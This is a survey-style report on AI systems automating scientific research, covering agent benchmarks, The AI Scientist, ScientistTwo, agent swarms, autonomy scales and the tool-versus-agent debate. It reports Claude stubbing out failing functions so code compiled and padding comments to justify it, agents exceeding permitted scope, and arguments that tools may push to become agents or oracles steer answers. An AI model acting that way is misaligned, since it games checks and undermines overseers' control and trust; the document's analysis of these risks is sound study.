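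In a harmless case from the Bun port, Sumner asked Claude to get all the parts of the program to compile, and Claude replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. The result compiled but did nothing useful. Claude also added long comments to justify such workarounds, so Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject anything that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it. The problem stopped within hours.

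A correct requirement isn't enough if the simulator that checks designs against it makes mistakes. Suppose an engineer wants a strong bracket, and the possible designs have an average strength of 100 units with a standard deviation of 10. The simulator's errors average zero and also have a standard deviation of 10, so it is as likely to overrate a randomly chosen design as to underrate it. But the design with the highest simulated strength probably came top partly because it is strong and partly because the simulator overrated it. With these numbers, on average, half of its simulated advantage over the average design is real and half is simulator error.

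Now suppose that one design in 10,000 triggers a bug that gives it a simulated strength of 1,000. The second and third columns of the table don't include the effect of this bug.

| Designs simulated | Simulated strength of the best | Its real strength, on average | Chance that at least one triggers the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 122 | 111 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 146 | 123 | 10% |
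| 1,000,000 | 169 | 134 | Almost 100% |

A longer search finds stronger brackets but also increases the overestimate of their strength. Drexler's margin of 50% would cover the ordinary errors. After a million designs, the engineer would allow the best bracket to carry 169 ÷ 1.5, or about 113 units, which is below its average real strength of 134. The margin would not cover the bug, because the engineer would still allow a load of 667 units on a bracket that can probably carry about 100. A person who tries ten designs will almost never encounter the bug, so a simulator that has worked well for people for years can still fail when a machine tries a million.

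AlphaChip's score is an estimate of this kind, because a layout's real performance can be measured only after other software has routed the wires. The San Diego group's first study found that the score did not correlate well with the final measurements. Goldie and colleagues dispute that analysis, but both sides agree that layouts should be judged by the final measurements.

Testing real hardware avoids the simulator's errors, but an optimiser can exploit a prototype too. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary program to design a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one, testing each candidate directly on a reconfigurable chip. The winning circuit worked, although some of the parts it needed had no wired connection to the rest. It apparently relied on physical quirks of that chip, because it worked less well on another chip of the same type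 and outside a narrow range of temperatures. Thompson had tested every candidate on the same chip in the same room, so the program did not select for circuits that would work elsewhere.

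## Carrying a research project from question to result

Each system described so far did part of a researcher's job, such as proposing a hypothesis, proving a theorem, running an experiment or building a design. A research project needs these parts done in sequence over days or months, and later parts depend on earlier ones.

### Why length matters

Suppose a project takes 100 steps, such as choosing a dataset, writing a function or reading a graph, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the project's chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the system also catches and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected mistake, and the chance of success rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

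| Steps that go wrong for good | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Number of steps with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

A system that makes lasting mistakes a tenth as often can therefore carry out projects about ten times as long. An improvement that barely affects performance on short tasks can determine whether a long project succeeds.

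Mistakes can matter less in real research than in the calculation, because many are harmless and a researcher can back out of a dead end. But some matter more, such as choosing a dataset that cannot answer the question, which wastes all the later work even if the agent does it perfectly. The calculation also assumes that the system repairs the mistakes it catches, but models are often poor at correcting their own reasoning.

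METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and works out the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. This length, called the agent's time horizon, is how long the task takes a person, and the agent may be much faster.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later found that a correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR reported only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, because it considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) puts the time horizon's doubling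 time at roughly seven months since 2019 and about four months for recent models.

A 50% chance of success is too low for most purposes. If mistakes occur at a constant rate, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours will succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about five hours, and 99% of the time on tasks that take about 14 minutes.

A month of human work is about 160 hours, ten times Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon. If horizons keep doubling every four months, agents would reach that length in the spring of 2027, a little over a year after Mythos Preview. But the trend may not carry over to research. METR's tasks come mostly from software and have goals that a program can check, while researchers often have to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

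### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI's program, The AI Scientist, was the first well-known attempt to automate a whole machine-learning project. It works only on a computer, so it needs no laboratory. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe its stages:

1. **Ideas.** A person names a subfield. The program builds up a collection of ideas, each with a title, a reason for pursuing it and a plan for experiments.
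2. **Literature search.** It looks up each idea in Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and on the web, and discards those too close to published work.
3. **Code.** The older version edits working code that a person has supplied as a template. The newer version writes its own.
4. **Experiments.** The newer version gets a basic method running, tunes its settings, carries out the research plan and then removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. At each stage it tries several variants and passes the best one on to the next. It takes notes after every experiment.
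5. **Paper.** It fills in a conference template section by section from its notes and graphs. Over 20 rounds it searches for work to cite and writes a reason for each citation.
6. **Review.** A language model writes five reviews of the paper, then plays the part of the conference official who reads them and decides.

To test the automated reviewer, Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions with those of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. For papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, its average accuracy on accepted and rejected papers was 66%. That matches the agreement between two human committees that reviewed the same papers for another conference in 2021.

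But the program accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while the human committees accepted 17%. It made up for this by rejecting fewer good papers. A developer who relied on such a reviewer to decide which papers to publish would let many poor ones through.

For the main test, the team submitted three papers by the newer version to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning, with the organisers' permission. The program formed its own questions within the workshop's theme, and nobody edited its papers. But people filtered the output at each stage, so the three papers were not a random sample. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers they received came from a machine, but not which ones.

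One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance, and the organisers said they would probably have accepted it. The team withdrew it, as planned. The other two did not reach the average needed. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

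Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the program independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* and found it much weaker. They ran the older version, which needs a template, on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the version that wrote the workshop papers.

Beel and colleagues asked the program for ways to reduce the energy that recommendation software uses. It proposed ten ideas, and they supplied two more. The program searched the literature by matching keywords and labelled all 12 as new. But one of them, training on small batches of data, was a well-known technique, and another, which Beel and colleagues had suggested themselves, was a method they knew from recent papers.

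Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. Some of the others ran but tested the wrong thing. In one, the program planned to compare four values of a setting but used the same value every time. Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers, and some still had placeholder text such as "Conclusions Here".

The program's reviewer rejected all seven papers, but for less serious faults than these. It also rejected nine of ten papers written by people, including four that a conference had accepted, so it was too strict in this version and too lenient in the later one. However, a paper cost about $6 in model use and took about 3.5 hours of human work. Beel and colleagues compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but still considered the system a significant advance.

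### Good engineering, poor judgement

A single acceptance is weak evidence of good research. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A developer could also submit many machine-written papers and report only the accepted ones, although Sakana's team reported all three of its results.

For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore chose judges who knew the question well. They gave an agent the main question from each of two unpublished papers and had researchers who had written those papers grade its work as a conference submission. These graders had also worded the questions, without hinting at an approach. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well training can control them. The other was about how to detect when new data given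 to a model that works with tables no longer resemble its earlier data.

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question it had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors for its experiments. It searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired its own computing environment when four rented machines kept crashing. The researchers had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agent, but none in its research code. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve.

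The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after tests too small to show whether they were right. On the persona question, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, it tried six signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. One author called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both runs spent less than half their budget for model use.

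The agent also had its drafts reviewed by other AI systems, including one that saw only the paper. The reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but they listed the serious ones alongside many minor ones, and the agent treated them all as similarly important. It usually added caveats and narrowed its claims without rethinking its data or methods, so in terms of the calculation above, it caught its mistakes but did not repair them.

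Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented results, and it dropped attractive claims that its experiments did not support. The researchers also found a few minor results interesting. For example, training a model on only the style of harmful answers did not make it behave badly in general, whereas training on the harmful answers themselves can.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew a machine had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. But neither bias can explain why the agent drew a general conclusion from six failed signals. When the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the failures recurred.

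Newer models might do better. Gusev and Bernal Neira list scores on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research: 10% for Opus 4.8, 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 65% for GPT-6 Astra (reported by its developer). But these tasks include analysing data and running simulations, which the agent could already do, and they do not test whether it would abandon a research plan at the right time.

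Better software around the same model might also help. ScientistTwo, a system from Google, uses Opus 4.8 for coding together with a Gemini model. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026, *ScientistTwo*) gave it 107 problems from papers accepted at leading conferences. For each problem, the system proposes ways to overcome the limitations of the published method. It tests each idea on part of the data, runs the promising ones on all of it, and removes components to see which ones produce the improvement. It then writes a paper, has an AI reviewer criticise it, and runs further experiments in response.

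ScientistTwo beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems. The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few large gains account for much of the average. On the 33 problems with a cost analysis, a project took two to three days and cost about $3,800. In one case the system improved a published method by 10.9%, then improved its own result by 9.6% and again by 8.2%.

The original researchers had already found a problem worth solving, collected datasets and decided how to measure success. The agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to make most of these decisions itself, and did badly at that part of the work. The two studies are therefore compatible, even though their conclusions differ.

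AI reviewers provided most of the evidence that ScientistTwo's papers were good. One of them, ScholarPeer, would have accepted 91.9% of the papers, but ScientistTwo had used ScholarPeer's criticism to revise them. An AI reviewer from Stanford that was not used in the revisions would have accepted 72.1%. On the 49 papers that the team studied in more detail, a second round of revisions raised ScholarPeer's acceptance rate from 79.6% to 93.9% and lowered the Stanford reviewer's from 73.5% to 69.4%. The second round probably did more to satisfy ScholarPeer than to improve the research.

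The Stanford reviewer may also be too lenient. Kirgis and colleagues found it the most lenient of the tools they tried. It recommended accepting early drafts from projects whose final papers the human experts rejected.

Nine human reviewers compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted papers written by people and rated the two groups equal overall. They preferred the system's choice of benchmarks and comparison methods but rated its own methods as slightly less sound. This is much stronger evidence than the AI reviews, although the system's builders ran the comparison. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not consistently match the conceptual breakthroughs of the best conference papers.

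### Letting agents choose the question

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, tested whether an agent could also choose its own research question. In a sentence or two, a person set the area as societal problems that can be studied with open data. The agent, which ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, then had to write at least 15 candidate questions, check them against earlier work and score them for qualities such as impact and novelty. GPT-6 Astra then criticised the top five.

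The agent could discard a question if, for example, there was no reliable data to check the answer against or the answer followed from the definitions. After the agent wrote a paper, Claude Opus 5.5 reran the analysis and reviewed the draft, and the agent had two hours to revise it. In all five runs that Fujimura reports, the agent finished without anyone giving it research advice.

In one of the reviews, an independent reviewer caught a conclusion that the agent's own control did not support. The agent had tested whether numerical summaries of satellite images help to match wetlands that flood in similar ways. In the control it had planned, shuffled satellite data changed the results about as much as the real data did, but the draft still presented the change as a finding. After the reviewer pointed this out, the agent wrote that it had not established any benefit from the satellite data.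 Unlike the agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study, it repaired the mistake, but this required restating a conclusion rather than starting a new line of research.

No person judged the final papers. Two other AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, gave them average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10 and rated them at or near workshop level. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer thought the study's design made the main answer partly predictable. Because AI reviewers can be lenient, these scores show only that the papers looked plausible to other models.

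The questions also depended heavily on the instructions. During development, when the instructions gave computer science as the field, the agent often chose topics such as data storage and document search. In one run, seven of its 15 candidate questions concerned compression, storage or avoiding repeated work, which resembled the limits the instructions placed on the run. After Fujimura replaced the field with a sentence about societal problems, 14 of 15 candidates concerned such problems. Other instructions changed too, so the sentence may not explain the whole difference.

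The agent had a whole society to study, but four of the five final papers used the same kind of satellite data. The agent needed a recent technology and public data with known answers, and few subjects offer both.

Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University gave agents more time and more freedom. They ran swarms, large groups of agents that work together, mostly on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They gave the swarms a topic or a whole field, a way to collect papers, and an instruction to keep making useful progress. The agents chose the problems, and a new agent with no memory of the work had to review each result.

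Within a few weeks the agents produced material for 45 potential papers, mostly in optimisation and quantum computing, and proposals for eight programmes of experiments. Twenty-two of the papers were complete drafts. In one, the agents claim to disprove a published conjecture. Its main result has a Lean proof, but the researchers have not yet checked that the Lean statement matches the claim in the draft. The subscriptions cost $800 a month, but the same use would have cost more than $15,000 at the developers' ordinary rates.

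The agents found and corrected some of their own errors. In one project they wrote software to certify lower limits on the answers to optimisation problems, and at first reported success on 269 of 289 test problems. Another agent discovered that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. The agents withdrew the claim, repaired the checking program and repeated the work, and this time they succeeded on 203 problems.

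Gusev and Bernal Neira read only part of the output and found no major scientific error in what they read. They consider most of the work solid and of ordinary importance, but say this is a judgement, not a measurement. Reviewing all 53 papers and proposals would take one person about 160 working days, at three days each.

Adding more reviewing agents would help less than one might expect. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine AI judges made such similar mistakes that they were worth about two independent ones. They propose that experts check a random sample of the results agents have approved and publish the error rate. If 6 of 100 sampled results were wrong, for instance, readers could expect roughly 6% of the rest to be wrong too. The swarms are good evidence that agents can produce candidate results quickly, but until someone does this check, there is only weak evidence about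 how many of those results are right.

### What the developers measure

AI companies also report how much of their research their models do, partly because automating this research could speed up the development of better models. Outsiders cannot check most of these figures, and the companies have an interest in showing progress.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

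In July, OpenAI had also said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in OpenAI's 81-page system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. The increase suggests that the company's work changed quickly. The estimate does not measure how good the research was or whether Claude chose the problems.

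Anthropic's automated alignment researchers were several AI agents working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They looked for better ways to train a strong model using guidance from a weaker one, which is a stand-in for people supervising a machine more capable than they are. People had already defined a clear score for judging the methods. Kirgis and colleagues list the project among tests that a program can score, and note that the agents reportedly did better than people in a limited comparison.

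### Choosing a problem that matters

The tests differ in how much they left to the machine and in who judged the results.

| Test | Who chose the question | Who judged the result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist at the ICLR workshop | The program, within the workshop's theme | Human reviewers who did not know which papers came from a machine | One of three papers above the average threshold |
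| Kirgis and colleagues | Authors of the original papers | The same authors | Both papers rejected |
| ScientistTwo | Authors of published papers | Mostly AI reviewers, with nine people for 33 papers | Equal overall to accepted papers, according to the nine people |
| Fujimura | The agent, within an area set in a sentence or two | AI reviewers | At or near workshop level |
| Gusev and Bernal Neira | The agents, within a topic or field | Other agents, and the researchers in part | No major error in the part people checked |

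The workshop was the only test in which a machine chose its own questions and independent people judged all the papers submitted. Its standard was low, and people had filtered the papers beforehand. The strongest result judged by people, ScientistTwo's, started from problems that good researchers had selected. So there is good evidence that machines can carry out a project once it has a clear question and a measure of success, but little evidence that they can find a question worth the effort.

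Fujimura considers this the weakest point of the question-choosing system, as Bisht and colleagues would expect. Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that the same weakness can affect a project long after the question has been chosen. Their agent was poor at judging which hypotheses deserved more time and which objections were fatal, both of which a researcher has to do. The team disagrees about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to get stuck on an early idea.

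Gusev and Bernal Neira reply that most science consists of small, sound steps, so an agent can do useful research without recognising a great problem. People are not reliable judges of importance either, since expert reviewers of the same paper agree only weakly. A limit measured on one model also may not hold for the next.

How much the weakness matters also depends on the field. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much progress at the leading AI companies comes from open-ended research and how much from steadily improving a known score. If most of it comes from improving scores, systems like ScientistTwo could automate a large part of the work without better judgement. They could automate less of the work in a field such as quantum gravity, where researchers disagree about what a solution must satisfy.

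Better judgement may also be hard to train. A system can use Lean to check a proof within minutes, but researchers may need years to find out whether a result was important. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest comparing agents' judgements with later outcomes, such as whether others used or replicated a result. An agent that learned from such outcomes would get feedback slowly and would learn nothing about promising questions that nobody had pursued.

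## How much autonomy discovery requires

People did part of the work in every project described so far. They chose the questions, loaded the robots, filtered the papers or corrected the chemistry. King's proposed autonomy scale measures how much of the work people do.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Only the calculations and searches that someone requests | All the science |
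| 1: Task | One bounded task, such as analysing a data set | Define the task, supply the inputs and interpret the result |
| 2: Workflow | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Select, approve and pass on information throughout |
| 3: Closed loop | Chooses and runs experiments, analyses them and updates a model | Set the question, the possible actions and the limits |
| 4: Research programme | Forms its own questions and hypotheses within a broad field, tests them and reports | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
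| 5: Open-ended science | Identifies important problems, invents concepts and methods, and runs long programmes | Nothing within the discovery process |

King wants evaluators to assign a level from a record of what people did, regardless of how the developer markets the system. The record should show who picked the problem, supplied the key hypothesis, fixed the failures and interpreted the result. Evaluators should also weigh each intervention, because replacing a bottle of reagent matters far less than supplying the decisive idea.

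The autonomy scale measures only who did the work. King asks researchers to report capability, risk, generality, scale, reliability and the importance of the discoveries separately. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also separates autonomy from capability, and recommends measuring how much involvement an agent requires from its user.

AlphaFold does a single task, so it has little autonomy. But its database contains predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Gusev and Bernal Neira's swarms chose their own problems, and the researchers considered most of the results of ordinary importance. A machine can therefore contribute to major discoveries with little autonomy if people do the rest of the work.

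### Six systems on the scale

The second column uses King's descriptions of how much each existing system automates. His comparison gives no level numbers, so the levels in this table are inferences from his definitions.

| System | King's description | Inferred level | Reason | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Predictor that runs no experiments | 1 | It does one bounded task | Chose the problem and the training data |
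| Google's Co-Scientist | Agentic system that relies on people for experiments | 2 | It links several tasks but needs people between them | Stated the goal, selected hypotheses and tested them |
| Adam | Full robotic execution, with revision by logic | 3 | It closed the loop for one kind of question | Chose the problem, built the model and maintained the robot |
| A-Lab | Full robotic synthesis, guided by a model | 3 | It changed its recipes after failures | Set the goal and the available operations |
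| The AI Scientist | Agentic system that works only on a computer | 4 when it runs alone, 2 in the workshop test | It formed its own questions, but people filtered its output | Named the theme and selected what went forward |
| Gusev and Bernal Neira's swarms | None | 4 | The agents chose problems within a topic or field | Set the topic and read part of the output |

None of the six reaches level 5. The AI Scientist has two levels because the same program can run with more or less help, so a level describes a particular project better than it describes a program.

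Autonomy can also vary within a project. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), nine developers of a language model for mathematics and search rated their own use of AI in 11 kinds of task on a five-level scale. Running experiments reached level 4, at which the AI plans and carries out work towards objectives that people set. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms was at level 2. These ratings are the developers' opinions, but they fit Kirgis and colleagues' study, in which the agent carried out experiments much better than it chose a direction.

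Other scales give very different results. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) puts A-Lab at level 5, the highest on its scale, because the laboratory's loop ran without supervision. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) places Robin and Co-Scientist in its top class, which is for systems that conduct the whole discovery cycle independently, although people ran the experiments for both. *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale on which level 5 means outperforming human scientists, so it has no place for a fully independent system that does poor science.

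*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) has a stricter rule, counting a feedback loop as closed only if the system completes it without any mandatory human decisions inside it. In the updated Eve's experiments, people reviewed the safety of every plan, so its laboratory loop would probably not count as closed, even if the reviewers never changed anything. King would give such a review little weight unless it contributed to the science.

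A closed loop can still produce unreliable results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems, mostly in computing, and classed nine as closed-loop. Seven of the nine only repeated their runs mechanically, and only one, which predates language-model agents, had outside validation inside the loop. These counts are approximate because the two people who classified the systems agreed less often about autonomy than about which files the developers had released.

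### The case for tools

An AI that makes discoveries without people involved at every step might have to be an agent. Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that even an AGI could remain a tool. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, quotes his case at length and argues against it.

Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes the route can ask for another. He describes such software as following two instructions:

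1. Calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the data.
2. Explain the calculation to the user, including the likely effects of the action and the alternatives.

An agent has the same first instruction as a tool, but its second is to carry out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all software, and expected this to remain true of AGI. A scientific tool could therefore calculate which experiment would best distinguish between two hypotheses and let a person decide whether to run it. He saw no reason to expect such a tool to deceive its user, because neither of its instructions is to bring about a result in the world. Bengio's Scientist AI belongs to the same tradition.

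Drexler developed a related idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects advanced AI to consist of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. In research, one service could search the literature, another could propose hypotheses, and others could criticise them, plan experiments and analyse data. Each might far outperform people at its task without pursuing the goal of the whole project. Drexler thinks services like these could also automate AI research, so AI could improve quickly without relying on a single agent that rewrites itself.

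Co-Scientist and the updated Eve already divide their work among agents in this way. But a person or a coordinating service still has to decide when to abandon a line of research, which Kirgis and colleagues' agent did badly. If people make that decision, they remain a bottleneck, but a coordinating service that makes it for years begins to look like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

### The case for agents

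Branwen thinks that tools will lose to agents for two reasons, the first of which is economic. If a person's review takes up half the time of each decision, then by Amdahl's law, speeding up the rest can at most double the overall speed. The person's review may also no longer improve the result. In chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. The programs kept improving, and by about 2007, in Branwen's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games.

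King cites broader evidence from a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Losses were particularly common in making decisions, and gains were more likely in creating something. These results support Branwen in cases where the machine is already better than the person. In the Molecule.one project, by contrast, chemists recognised incompatible materials that the AI's plan had overlooked.

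Branwen's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system learns more from data it has chosen. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest toxic dose of a drug among 1,000 increasing doses. If it has to choose all its tests in advance, it must include nearly every dose to be certain. If it sees each result before choosing the next test, it can start in the middle and discard half the remaining doses every time. Ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In general, locating a threshold to within a fraction ε of the range takes about 1/ε tests with a fixed plan, but only about log₂(1/ε) when each test depends on earlier results.

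AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, benefited from choosing its own data. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which produced positions the human games did not contain. Branwen applies the same reasoning to choices inside a program, such as which part of the input to examine and how long to calculate.

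He also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can do anything a tool can by choosing only to answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. It does not show that the best agent is strictly better, or that a real agent would limit itself to answering questions when people wanted it to.

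Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that an AI tool may recommend turning itself into an agent. Suppose someone asks it for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to make it an agent with that goal. The plan might do this implicitly, by having people consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

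A reader of Armstrong's post objected that a tool told to do a finite job "and stop" would not create an agent that carries on. The reply was that the tool could suggest a plan and stop, but the plan could still be to turn the tool into an agent. Whether this is a serious risk depends on what the tool is asked. A scientist who asks which of 400 genes to test next can only get a gene as an answer, but one who asks for a plan to cure a disease could be told to give the system a laboratory and a budget.

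### Choosing a step and having a goal

Branwen counts everything from selecting a number inside a program to moving a robot arm as an action. This broad definition makes it easy to confuse choosing the next step with having a lasting goal. A system with a lasting goal works towards some state of the world across tasks, and has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it.

The search for the toxic dose requires no such goal. It tests the middle of the remaining range each time and ends after ten tests. A person could run every test and type in the results, and the search would still need only ten. The choices a program makes while calculating are also compatible with Karnofsky's proposal, since they are all part of his first instruction.

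BATCHIE, a program that King describes, chooses experiments in this way for real drug screens, selecting the drug combinations that will most improve its model of how cells respond. In a screen with 206 drugs and 16 types of cell, it made useful predictions after about 4% of the possible experiments. This approach is called active learning, and King considers it the standard machine learning method closest to science. He thinks reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts to maximise a reward, fits less well because experiments are slow and their value is hard to express as a single number. Branwen, by contrast, holds that every sufficiently hard problem becomes a reinforcement learning problem.

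How much research slows when a person makes the decisions depends mainly on how long each test takes. An hour's wait for approval lengthens a four-day yeast experiment by about 1% but makes a one-minute computer test take 61 times as long. Branwen's economic argument is therefore strong in programming and mathematics and much weaker in a biology laboratory, unless approvals take days.

Agents also have less of an advantage where mistakes can do serious damage. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* recommends more supervised systems instead of full autonomy at national facilities shared by many research groups, because a failure there would be too damaging. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) argues that the main limit on autonomous science is the gap between what systems can propose and what people can trust. If that is right, removing human supervision gains little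 until the results become more reliable.

Most steps in the discovery loop require a system to make choices, such as which hypotheses to develop, which experiment to run and whether to suspect the theory or the instrument after a strange result. Updating probabilities with Bayes' theorem is an exception, because the result follows from the evidence and the starting odds. A robot may also have to correct its movements faster than anyone could approve them.

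Choosing the research question seems the step most likely to need a lasting goal. A person who wants to cure a disease has a reason to prefer some questions to others and to continue after years of failure. But a machine can choose questions without caring about the outcome, by applying a standard of importance that people give it. King distinguishes a system that generates its own scientific questions from one that claims the authority to decide what science should be for. He thinks a machine can estimate how much an answer would reduce uncertainty or help other research, but that people should decide which human needs come first.

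Long projects need continuity, which records can provide. Laboratories pursue the same question for decades while their staff change, and a series of bounded AI services could likewise continue a project from a shared notebook and plan. So no step in the discovery loop clearly requires a machine to have lasting goals of its own.

In practice, a system with a standing instruction, a budget, a long memory and permission to start new tasks may behave much as if it had a lasting goal, even if each component only finishes the job it was given. Training can also produce goals that the work does not require, as Karnofsky himself later warned.

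### A search for a drug target

Suppose a group wants to find a protein that a drug could block to slow kidney scarring. It has 400 candidate genes. In each two-week round, its robots can switch off 20 of them, one at a time, in cultured kidney cells and measure how much collagen the cells make. Collagen is the main protein in scar tissue.

In the question-and-answer version, the group asks an AI system which 20 genes to test first. The system reads the literature, ranks the genes and explains why. The group spends a week checking the ranking, removes genes that the heart also needs, and sets up the experiment. The system does nothing until the group returns with the results and asks again.

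In the open-ended version, the group tells the system to find treatable causes of kidney scarring and gives it control of the robots and a budget. After three rounds, the system notices that switching off some of the most promising genes reduces collagen only because it makes the cells sick. It adds a test of cell health and discards those genes. Later it suspects that immune cells start the scarring and, without being asked, begins growing them with kidney cells.

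| | Question and answer | Open-ended programme |
|---|---|---|
| Genes it could test in 18 weeks | 120, in six rounds | 180, in nine rounds |
| Unexpected clue | Waits until someone asks about it | The system can follow it at once |
| Wrong conclusion in round two | People can catch it before round three | It may affect 140 later tests if nobody reviews the work |
| Choice of direction | Stays with the group | May change between reviews |

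The figure of 180 assumes that the system spends every round on the original list. Each round it spends on immune cells leaves 20 genes on that list untested. Spending rounds this way may be an excellent decision or a distraction, and the group may not find out which until its next review. The group also learns less, because it no longer has to understand each ranking before acting on it.

A third arrangement keeps most of the benefits. The group could let the system choose genes from the list and add standard controls, but require it to stop after nine rounds. The system would still save the week between rounds and could still discover that some of the cells were sick. It would have to propose the work on immune cells and wait for permission. This arrangement is level 3 on King's scale, and the system needs no goal that lasts beyond the 18 weeks.

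The group might reach this arrangement by asking the tool how to run the search fastest. An honest answer would be to let the tool control the robots, as Armstrong predicts. The advice would be sound, and the group could follow it while keeping the fixed list and the end date. If the group dropped both to save more time, it would have moved to level 4 on the tool's recommendation.

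## Keeping an artificial scientist under human control

The kidney group could let its system choose experiments and still keep control, because the group had fixed the list of genes and the end date. People control an artificial scientist if they set its aims, decide which actions it may take, can understand and check its results, and can stop the work. A group may have only some of these powers. The physicists with the AI-designed gravitational-wave detectors could verify the designs and stop the work at any time, but they did not understand the idea behind the designs. The power to stop the work is useful only if people notice when something is wrong.

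OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that agents in their research and testing had exceeded their permitted scope, so telling an agent its limits is not enough. Some researchers want to build a system that has no goals, and others have proposed one that knows nothing about people. Someone would still have to check what either system produces.

### A scientist without goals

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a system that only answers questions an oracle. The battery group could ask an oracle which ceramic to make next, then decide whether to make it. But an oracle with a goal of its own could choose answers that lead people to advance that goal. Bostrom suggests comparing the answers of several oracles with different designs, which helps only if the oracles do not share a mistake or a goal that misleading answers would serve.

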